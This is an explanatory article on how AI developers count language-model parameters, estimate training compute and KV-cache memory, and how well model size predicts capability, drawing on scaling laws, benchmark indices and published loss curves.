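DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the training compute Meta published.

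| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Memory for the weights | About 850 GB, mostly at 4 bits | About 810 GB at 16 bits |
| Operations per token, short context | 98 billion | 810 billion |
| Pretraining compute | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

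V4 Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama and was trained on twice as many tokens, but its pretraining took about a quarter of the compute. The difference comes from the feed-forward networks. Llama's have an inner width of 53,248, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). If each has three matrices, as V4 Pro's experts do, they hold about 330 billion of the model's 405 billion parameters, and every token uses all 330 billion. In V4 Pro, each token uses 28 billion of the experts' 1,551 billion parameters.

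Someone who mistakenly used V4 Pro's total instead of its active count would get 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30 times too much.

The training formula has the same problem with long contexts. *CWM* adds an attention term to it, which for Llama comes to 4% at a context of 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on texts of 4,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. It did not publish how many of the 33 trillion training tokens belonged to each stage, so readers can't calculate the attention term exactly.

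The formula also assumes a single clean run, but DeepSeek's training was sometimes unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. After each jump, its software went back a short way and restarted with a modified routing method, which slowed training by about 20% while in use. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as negligible. The formula doesn't count the calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, or any of the experiments that led to the final design.

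Pretraining tokens also don't account for the compute used in post-training, which is a bigger gap. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It trained each specialist on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training favours the ones that score well. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to imitate the specialists. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a lot of text before it learns from any of it, and each token it writes takes 2 operations per active parameter. The technical report gives the pretraining tokens but no compute figure for these stages. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) gives neither training tokens nor training compute.

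The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only V4 Pro's pretraining, so it is best read as a lower estimate for all of its training. The difference could matter legally, because EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the pretraining figure is within 3% of that threshold.

### Attention design and the memory cost of long inputs

A model stores what attention will need from each earlier token, because reprocessing the whole input for every new token would be extremely slow. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values", the two vectors that ordinary attention keeps. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each user's conversation needs its own.

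In many models, the attention heads share eight sets of keys and values of size 128. At two bytes per number, the cache for this design takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. If V4 Pro used this design in its 61 layers, a single million-token input would need 262 GB, nearly a third as much as the weights. DeepSeek says its V4 models need about 2% as much cache as this design, which is about 5 GB for the same input to V4 Pro.

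DeepSeek V4 Pro reduces the size of its key-value cache through design details that barely affect the parameter count. It stores one vector that serves as both key and value, merges these vectors across groups of four or 128 tokens, and stores most of the numbers at eight bits instead of 16. If DeepSeek had merged every eight tokens instead of every four in the lightly compressed layers, the cache would be almost half the size, but the model would still have 1.6 trillion parameters.

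As a result, a small model can need more memory for long inputs than a very large one. A dense coding model in Raschka's gallery has 33 billion parameters and a cache that takes 208 KiB (about 213,000 bytes) per token. At the model's maximum of 524,288 tokens, the cache takes 112 GB, while the weights take only 66 GB at two bytes each. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its cache takes 33 KiB per token, according to the gallery. Most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token.

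For a company choosing a model to run on its own machines, these details can matter more than the parameter count. If 20 users each submit a very long document, the weights take up memory only once, but each document needs its own cache.

### Catalogues and their corrections

Independent catalogues spare readers much of the work of going through a configuration file. Raschka describes one in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*. It began with diagrams drawn for articles on new models, and each entry now has a diagram and a fact sheet with the model's size, context length, attention design and mix of layers. Most entries link to the configuration file and the technical report, and readers can compare two models side by side. Raschka leaves missing figures blank instead of borrowing estimates from unrelated sources. The gallery covers only the parts of a model that handle text, so an entry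 may omit the components for images or sound.

Raschka asks readers to report mistakes and records the corrections in the gallery's changelog. V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4 Pro, was added to the gallery in April 2026, and Raschka corrected its layer counts on 23 November. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) now lists two layers that look only at the most recent tokens, 21 with light compression and 20 with heavy compression. Four days before that correction, Raschka revised 19 diagrams and corrected some of the data behind the gallery's memory calculator.

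The V4-Flash correction concerns the kind of detail that can't be checked against a parameter count. In V4 Pro, a lightly compressed layer has only 8% more attention parameters than a heavily compressed one, and attention is a tiny part of the total, so mixing up the two kinds of layer would barely change the total. But a lightly compressed layer stores 32 times as many cache entries for the same text, so the same mistake can distort an estimate of the cache size. Anyone who depends on such an estimate should check the entry against the developer's configuration file.

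### What the figures leave out

All of these calculations describe a model's size and architecture, but models that share both can have very different parameter values, depending on their training. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, took Moonshot's Kimi K3 and trained it further to reason more briefly. Raschka's tables list the resulting model, Ember-1, with the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters as the original. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next also shares its architecture with an earlier model, Qwen3-Next, whose pretrained parameters Alibaba trained further for coding. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next beat much larger models on coding tasks, a result that could not have been predicted from its configuration file.

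The published figures also don't show what a model was trained on. The compute formula uses the number of training tokens, not their content, so the result for V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens would be the same if they were all physics papers or all advertising. DeepSeek's technical report lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among the data, but doesn't give the proportions. According to the model card, the data is partly public and partly licensed, and a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs for later training may come from user input. The card doesn't name any datasets.

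A parameter count and architecture also don't show what safeguards a model has. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous request can have the same number of layers and experts as one that complies. A developer may also run a separate filter, which wouldn't appear in the model's configuration. DeepSeek's model card has no section on safety tests, and the technical report's table of contents lists general benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office tasks and coding, but not safety. Outsiders can download V4 Pro and test how it behaves if they have enough hardware to run it.

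## Why are published sizes hard to compare across developers?

Different pages list DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller counterpart to V4 Pro, at 158, 167, 284, 285 or 304 billion parameters. Most of the gaps exist because developers have never agreed on which parameters to count in a model's published size. Many of the counting rules change the figure by only a few percent, but some change it by half or more, and the headline figure rarely shows which rule the developer used.

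### Total and active parameters

Comparing one model's total parameter count with another's active count produces the widest gaps. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Moonshot model, gives 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. K2 is therefore about 2.5 times as large as the dense Llama 3.1 405B by total parameters, but less than a tenth as large by active parameters.

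OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the smaller of its two open-weight models as "surprisingly competitive, despite being 6 times smaller". That is a fair description of total parameters, since the models have 20.9 and 116.8 billion, a ratio of 5.6. But they have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger model does only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, which makes the smaller model's performance less surprising.

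The choice between total and active parameters also affects efficiency comparisons. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), an analysis of what the OpenAI model of that name needs to run, divides each model's speed by its active parameters. By this measure, the OpenAI model scores about 12 times higher than Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba (8.66 tokens per second per billion active parameters, against 0.74). Multiplying these scores by the active parameter counts gives speeds of roughly 31 and 24 tokens per second, so the OpenAI model was about 30% faster. Dividing speed by total parameters instead would make its score twice Qwen3-32B's.

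### Names and rounding

The name of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French developer Mistral AI released in 2023, suggests 56 billion parameters. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the total as 47 billion. Mistral's paper, *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), gives 13 billion active parameters, because only two of the eight experts run for each token.

The multiplication fails because only the feed-forward networks come in eight copies. All eight experts share the same attention and vocabulary tables. A reader can work out the split from the two published counts. If E is the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, and S is the size of the shared parts, then:

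- S + 8E = 47 billion
- S + 2E = 13 billion

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 6E = 34 billion, so each expert (E) has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared parts (S) have about 1.7 billion. One expert plus the shared parts is about 7.3 billion, which is presumably the source of the "7B". Multiplying that by eight counts the shared parts eight times instead of once.

Other names are just rounded. OpenAI says it uses "120b" in the name gpt-oss-120b for simplicity, and the error is only 3 billion parameters. Rounding matters more for the largest models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as a "3T-Class" model, although it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the 200 billion difference is more than the total size of gpt-oss-120b.

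### Vocabulary tables

Developers also differ over whether to count the two vocabulary tables, one for input and one for output. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that it counts the output table, but not the input table, towards the active parameters. Each table has 0.58 billion parameters (201,088 × 2,880). Under OpenAI's rule, gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters. Counting both tables would give 4.2 billion, and counting neither would give 3.0 billion.

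OpenAI's rule works well for estimating how much arithmetic a model does, but DeepSeek counted parameters differently for DeepSeek-V3. Its notes on the weight files list 36.7 billion active parameters, including 0.9 billion for each table. Under OpenAI's rule, which leaves out one table, the count would be 35.8 billion.

DeepSeek may have changed its rule since then. Its published figure for V4 Pro is 49 billion active parameters. The part-by-part count came to 48.8 billion with only the output table included, which rounds to 49 billion. Adding the input table would bring the count to 49.7 billion, which rounds to 50 billion.

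Mistral sometimes publishes parameter counts both with and without the embeddings (the input table) and output layers. Its Large 4, released in October 2026, has 52 billion active parameters with them and 49 billion without, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026). The feature list in the same entry gives only the larger figure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also has a headline figure of 49 billion, but that figure probably includes the output table, which Mistral's 49 billion leaves out.

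The tables make up a bigger share of a smaller model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with both tables, for a model with 119 billion in total. Mistral AI's Hugging Face card for the model, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, lists 6.5 billion active parameters, which may be the 6 billion figure with less rounding.

### Extra modules and encoders

DeepSeek (2024) reported 671 billion total parameters for V3, but the download on Hugging Face has 685 billion. DeepSeek explains in the model card that the other 14 billion belong to a module for multi-token prediction. V4 Pro has an extra block of the same kind. V3's module shares the main model's vocabulary tables, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*, so anyone counting it separately must avoid counting those tables twice. The 671 billion figure is better for comparing V3 with other models because the main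 model can write text without the module.

DeepSeek's later models grew in the same way. The preview of V4 Flash had 284 billion parameters, and the official release of July 2026 has 304 billion. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731* explains that the main model is the same size and the extra 20 billion are in an attached drafting module for speculative decoding. V4 Pro's August version has a similar module, but about half of the apparent rise from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion is rounding. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026) gives the more exact total of 1.65 trillion.

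Models that accept images need an encoder, a component that turns a picture into vectors the language model can process. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives Mistral Large 3 a total of 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active. Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, lists a language model with 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and a vision encoder with 2.5 billion. The figures in the announcement evidently include the encoder in both counts. The model doesn't use the encoder when a prompt has no image, so 39 billion is the right active count for text. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists the encoder separately, and its 401 million parameters are too few to change the rounded total of 2.8 trillion.

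### Effective sizes and reused layers

Google named its Gemma 3n models, which are designed for phones and laptops, after their "effective" size. The card for the larger model, Google's *gemma 3n E4B it*, lists a raw count of 8 billion parameters, twice the number in the name.

Much of the difference is in per-layer embeddings, extra tables that supply each layer with data about the token. A phone can keep these tables in ordinary storage instead of working memory and fetch what it needs. It can also skip loading the parts that handle images and sound. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, the smaller model, E2B, normally loads more than 5 billion parameters but needs only 1.91 billion in memory with both techniques. The "E" figure therefore describes the memory load under favourable conditions, for text only. For E4B, NVIDIA's *Gemma 3n e4b-it Overview* (2025) lists 4 billion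 parameters in the base model and about 6.8 billion with the per-layer tables. The remaining 1.2 billion or so are probably the image and audio parts.

The two Gemma 3n models also overlap, since E4B contains all of E2B's parameters. Adding their sizes together would count E2B twice.

Google kept the "E" for Gemma 4 in April 2026, but the same family includes a mixture-of-experts model called 26B-A4B, where the "A" stands for active. Both E4B and A4B indicate about 4 billion parameters, but Rosa Del Mar (2026) lists a download of 6.33 GB for E4B and 17.99 GB for 26B-A4B.

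When a model reuses layers, its published parameter count understates how much computation it does. Inkling 2 Mini's published active parameter count is about 37% too low as a measure of that computation.

### File listings

Hugging Face shows a parameter count next to each model's files, but quantization can make that count inaccurate. In a discussion titled *Is 158B or 284b params ?*, users asked why the site listed DeepSeek's V4 Flash at 158 billion parameters when the model card gave 284 billion.

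A program can undercount a model's weights when software packs small numbers together. A four-bit weight fills half a byte, so two fit into one stored element. The forum thread *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization* gives the example of a matrix of 16 weights stored as eight elements, which a program that counts elements would report as eight weights.

The same reasoning roughly reproduces the 158 billion. The router-selected experts make up 96% of V4 Flash and take 4.25 bits per weight, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*. The extra quarter of a bit is a scaling factor, one byte for every 32 weights. The count is then:

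- experts: 273 billion weights, two to an element, or 136 billion elements
- scaling factors: 273 billion ÷ 32, or 9 billion
- everything else: 11 billion

That makes 156 billion. NVIDIA's compressed copy, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4*, uses a format with twice as many scaling factors, which should add another 9 billion. Hugging Face lists it at 167 billion, 9 billion more than the original.

| Listed size of V4 Flash | Source | What the figure covers |
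|---|---|---|
| 158 billion | Hugging Face's count for the preview | Stored elements, most holding two weights |
| 167 billion | Hugging Face's count for NVIDIA's copy | The same, with more scaling factors |
| 284 billion | DeepSeek's card on Hugging Face | The main model |
| 285 billion | DeepSeek's separate model card | Probably the main model, rounded differently |
| 304 billion | July 2026 release | The main model and the drafting module |

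Packing several weights into each stored element can make a model's listed parameter count much less than half its true count. In *Model parameters confusion*, Ujjwal-Tyagi asked about a listing of 171 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5, a successor to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Packing two weights per element would only halve the count, so the file presumably packs more into each one.

Estimating the parameter count from the file size is also unreliable without knowing the number of bits per parameter. The gpt-oss-120b file is 60.8 GiB, or 65.3 GB. Someone who assumed the usual two bytes per parameter would get 33 billion parameters, just over a quarter of the true total. File names can mislead too. One copy of V4 Flash has "BF16", a common 16-bit format, in its name but still holds the original 4.25-bit experts. It takes up 162 GB, while a real 16-bit copy would take up 568 GB.

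### Training tokens

Developers who publish a model's size often also publish the number of training tokens, but a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and tokenizers' vocabularies differ in size. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, Kimi K3's has about 160,000 and DeepSeek V4's has 129,280. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so it usually splits the same text into fewer tokens.

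Token counts depend on the tokenizer. If two developers train on the same 60 trillion characters, one whose tokenizer averages 4 characters per token will report 15 trillion tokens, and one whose tokenizer averages 4.4 will report 13.6 trillion. That gap is wider than the one between DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion tokens) and Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion), so the published figures don't show which of those two models was trained on more text. Pretraining loss, which laboratories also compare, depends on the tokenizer too.

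A training token count normally includes repeats. A developer who trains a model on the same 5 trillion tokens three times can report 15 trillion training tokens. OpenAI disclosed how often it repeated data for GPT-3, whose 300 billion training tokens included about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but less than half of the filtered web crawl. Two models with equal token counts may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of distinct text.

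Some token counts are only lower bounds. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss on "trillions of tokens". DeepSeek gives a figure of more than 32 trillion for V4 Flash, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists "More than 10 Trillion Tokens". Both statements are true, but using NVIDIA's figure in the formula for training compute would give less than a third of the right answer.

### Training compute

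The main difficulty in comparing training compute is knowing which work each developer included. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one NVIDIA H100 chip running for one hour) and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. The figure appears under pretraining, but OpenAI calls it the time for "the training run", which could also cover the reinforcement learning that followed.

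The two models' training hours also don't match their sizes. The smaller model has 70% as many active parameters, so with the same number of tokens it should have needed about 70% of the compute, but it used little more than a tenth of the chip time. OpenAI may have trained it on far fewer tokens, or the chips may have run more efficiently on it. Without token counts, readers can't tell these explanations apart.

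Mistral's figures are even harder to use. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists 3,000 H200 chips for Large 3. Chip counts are little help in estimating compute unless the developer also reports how long the chips ran, since three months of training uses three times as much compute as one month on the same chips.

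Post-training can change a model greatly without affecting a compute figure based on pretraining. For the July release of V4 Flash, DeepSeek kept the main model's architecture and size and changed only the post-training. The new version beat the preview of the much larger V4 Pro in all of DeepSeek's published results on agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step tasks with tools. The pretraining formula still gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both versions of Flash.

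Failed runs also make the figures harder to compare. Moonshot reports that K2's pretraining had no sudden jumps in the loss, whereas DeepSeek had to repeat some steps when training V4. A developer that adds up chip-hours will normally include such repeats, but one that multiplies parameters by tokens will leave them out. Neither method counts a run that the developer abandoned and restarted from scratch, unless the developer adds it.

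The biggest omission from a published figure may be the work on another model that was used in training. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning this way from a model in the company's R1 series. In its README, DeepSeek reports only 0.1 million GPU hours for all the stages after pretraining and does not say whether that includes any of the work on R1.

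A hypothetical example shows how much compute a published figure could leave out. Training a dense student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters also processes every token so that the student can copy its predictions, that takes another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 17 times as much. Training the teacher would take still more compute, which a developer could reasonably leave out if it had built the teacher for other purposes. But a reader who sees only the figure of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP would wrongly think that a competitor with no teacher could produce the same student with that much compute.

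### Three models on one footing

To compare sizes fairly, a reader has to apply the same counting rule to every model. The sizes in the table exclude image encoders and prediction modules, leaving only the language model, and the active parameter counts follow OpenAI's rule.

| Model | Published claim | Adjustment | Comparable total | Comparable active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | "120b"; 5.1 billion active | Replace the name with the exact count | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
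| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion in the download; 37 billion active | Remove the 14-billion module; subtract the input table from the exact active count of 36.7 billion | 671 billion | 35.8 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion; 41 billion active | Use the card's figures without the encoder | 673 billion | About 39 billion |

The adjustments reverse the order of the two largest models. DeepSeek-V3 is 10 billion parameters larger than Mistral Large 3 in the published figures but 2 billion smaller after adjustment. The 39 billion figure for Mistral Large 3 is the least certain entry, because Mistral left the vocabulary tables out of its headline count for Large 4. If it did the same for Large 3, the comparable figure would be slightly higher.

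Readers wouldn't need to make these adjustments if developers stated:

- the exact total and active counts, and whether each includes the input and output tables
- the size of every encoder, prediction module or other add-on, on its own line
- how many times each layer runs per token, and which parameters can stay out of working memory
- the number of bits per parameter in the released files
- the number of training tokens, the tokenizer, the amount of text in bytes, and how much of it was repeated
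- the training compute, with separate figures for pretraining, post-training, abandoned runs and any teacher model

Most of the information about size would fit in a few lines. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss covers much of it in a six-row table and a two-sentence note, although it gives no exact token count or breakdown of the compute.

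## Does a larger model mean a more capable one?

When one developer trains several models in the same way, the larger ones are usually more capable. Size is a much weaker guide when comparing models from different developers and years. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind, has 280 billion parameters. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, released in 2024, has 3.8 billion but scores higher on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

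### Scaling laws and Chinchilla

The belief that bigger is better came from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its parameters, training data and training compute. Researchers derive them by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as any of the three grows, as long as the other two are large enough not to limit it. For parameters, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the parameter count, so doubling the size cuts the loss by about 5% and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%.

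According to the study, developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly used their extra compute to build larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number for Gopher. Because the amount of data varied so little, a model's parameter count was a fair guide to both its training compute and its ability.

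In 2022, DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about as much compute as Gopher but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60% for Gopher.

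Their formula explains the result:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
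| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Under the Chinchilla scaling formula, Gopher's limited training data added about five times as much to its prediction error as its limited size did, so more parameters would barely have helped. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got different constants, so these values are rough.

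Size remained a good guide to capability within a family of similar models. Meta's first LLaMA models came in four sizes, and Epoch AI scores the 7-billion-parameter model at 91, the 13-billion at 96, the 33-billion at 106 and the 65-billion at 109.

### What has weakened the link

Chinchilla's recipe gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for much longer. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Llama 3 8B scores 116.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 114.6 of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

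Longer training doesn't fully explain that result. By the usual formula, training PaLM on 780 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B matched PaLM with less than a third of the compute, so Meta must also have had better data or methods.

Distillation also weakens the link between size and capability, because a small model can gain ability from a large one. Google used distillation to train Gemma 3 27B.

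Reinforcement learning gave developers a way to improve a model without making it larger. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters in late 2024 that their next large models were falling short of expectations. The companies were turning to fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and to having models work through a problem in several steps.

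GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, became the main example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. But TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) describes an analysis in which GPT-4.5's benchmark results roughly matched the predictions of a scaling curve. These accounts can both be right, because GPT-4.5 may have improved as much as its size predicted while rivals gained more from reinforcement learning. Scaling laws don't predict that doubling the compute will double the scores. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scores 141.

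Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't prove that either caused it.

Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, because they first work through the problem in a long text called a chain of thought. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10 billion operations per token, or about 100 trillion for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B would do that many operations in about 126 tokens. A small model can therefore use more computation on a question than a model with eighty times as many active parameters.

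### How fast efficiency is improving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of better algorithms in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index. The difficulty is that old and new models rarely take the same tests, because the old tests become too easy. Their solution was to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using one formula:

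score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models have benchmarks in common with each of them.

Using that scale, the researchers found that the training compute later models needed to match the capability of earlier ones fell about sixfold a year, though with large uncertainty. A 2024 study also led by Ho, which used prediction error instead of benchmark scores, had found a gain of about threefold a year, with a plausible range from less than twofold to about fivefold. Both studies depend on training-compute figures that outsiders often have to estimate, and "algorithms" here includes better training data. Kaplan,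 now Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, and says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference series of models would need for the same benchmark results. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. The "densing law" is the paper's finding that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly elevenfold a year.

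Density has risen much faster than compute efficiency. If a developer follows Chinchilla's recipe and shrinks the model and its data in equal proportion, using a sixth of the compute makes the model only about 2.4 times smaller. Much of the rise in density may therefore come from training small models for longer and distilling larger ones into them, which use extra compute that the density measure doesn't include.

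The result also depends on the starting point. Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, scores slightly above Llama 3.1 405B, which came out less than eight months earlier. It is fifteen times smaller, while the densing law predicts a reduction of about 4.5-fold. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had already matched the Llama model within two months of the latter's release. Measured from Qwen2.5-72B, the reduction is 2.7-fold in six months, slightly less than the law predicts.

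Another objection is that benchmarks can overstate how capable small models are. Developers can choose training data that resembles the tests, and test questions can leak into the data by accident. High capability per parameter on a few benchmarks also may not extend to other tasks, since recall of obscure facts still rises with total parameters.

### How well size ranks open-weight models

Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 include those for open-weight models of eight sizes released that year. The table shows the highest-scoring version at each size, with the uncertainty range for its score.

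| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 145.1 | 142.5–146.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 37 billion | 144.7 | 141.8–147.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 480 billion | 35 billion | 142.9 | 138.3–145.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 132.7 | 122.8–134.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 235 billion | 22 billion | 145.3 | 142.0–147.8 |
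| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 139.6 | 134.5–142.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 129.8 | 121.0–131.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 130.7 | 120.1–133.3 |

In 22 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, the model with more total parameters has the higher score. The model with more active parameters scores higher in 17 of 27 pairs, excluding the two Llama 4 models, which have equal active parameter counts. Guessing would be right about half the time. Total size is therefore somewhat predictive, but there are large exceptions. The highest-scoring model has less than a quarter of Kimi K2's parameters, and Maverick scores seven points below gpt-oss-120b despite being more than three times as large.

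The ranges are also wide enough that the order of the top four could easily change. Scores differ as much between versions of the same model as between models of different sizes. DeepSeek-V3 gained eight points between March and September 2025, from 136.5 to 144.7, with almost no change in its parameter count. Qwen3-235B gained six points in three months. The five highest-scoring models in the table range from 117 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but their scores are less than six points apart.

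These models are about a year old, but the pattern has continued in at least one newer case. The July 2026 release of V4 Flash beat the V4 Pro preview on agentic benchmarks with less than a fifth as many parameters.

### Pretraining loss as another measure

How well a model predicts text is a more direct measure of its capability than its size. OpenAI and Anthropic both published this measure for their closed models in late 2026, although neither disclosed the models' sizes.

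Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, repeats this for every token in a test text and averages the results to get the loss.

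Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the curve for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, and 0.761 means about 47%.

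The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. A model could do well on text it saw in training by memorizing it, so the test text has to be new to the model, and private code is easy to keep out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

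Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that this curve is based on little test data and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change, but still doubts that the acceleration is a measurement error. The curve is also nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period, so most of the progress must have come from post-training and reasoning.

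### Why the two curves have different heights

Anthropic's loss curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026. These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Taken literally, they would mean that Claude 1 predicted text far better than OpenAI's best model three and a half years later, which is not credible.

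Losses per token aren't comparable between models partly because tokenizers differ. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 900 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, the loss is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead would remove this problem.

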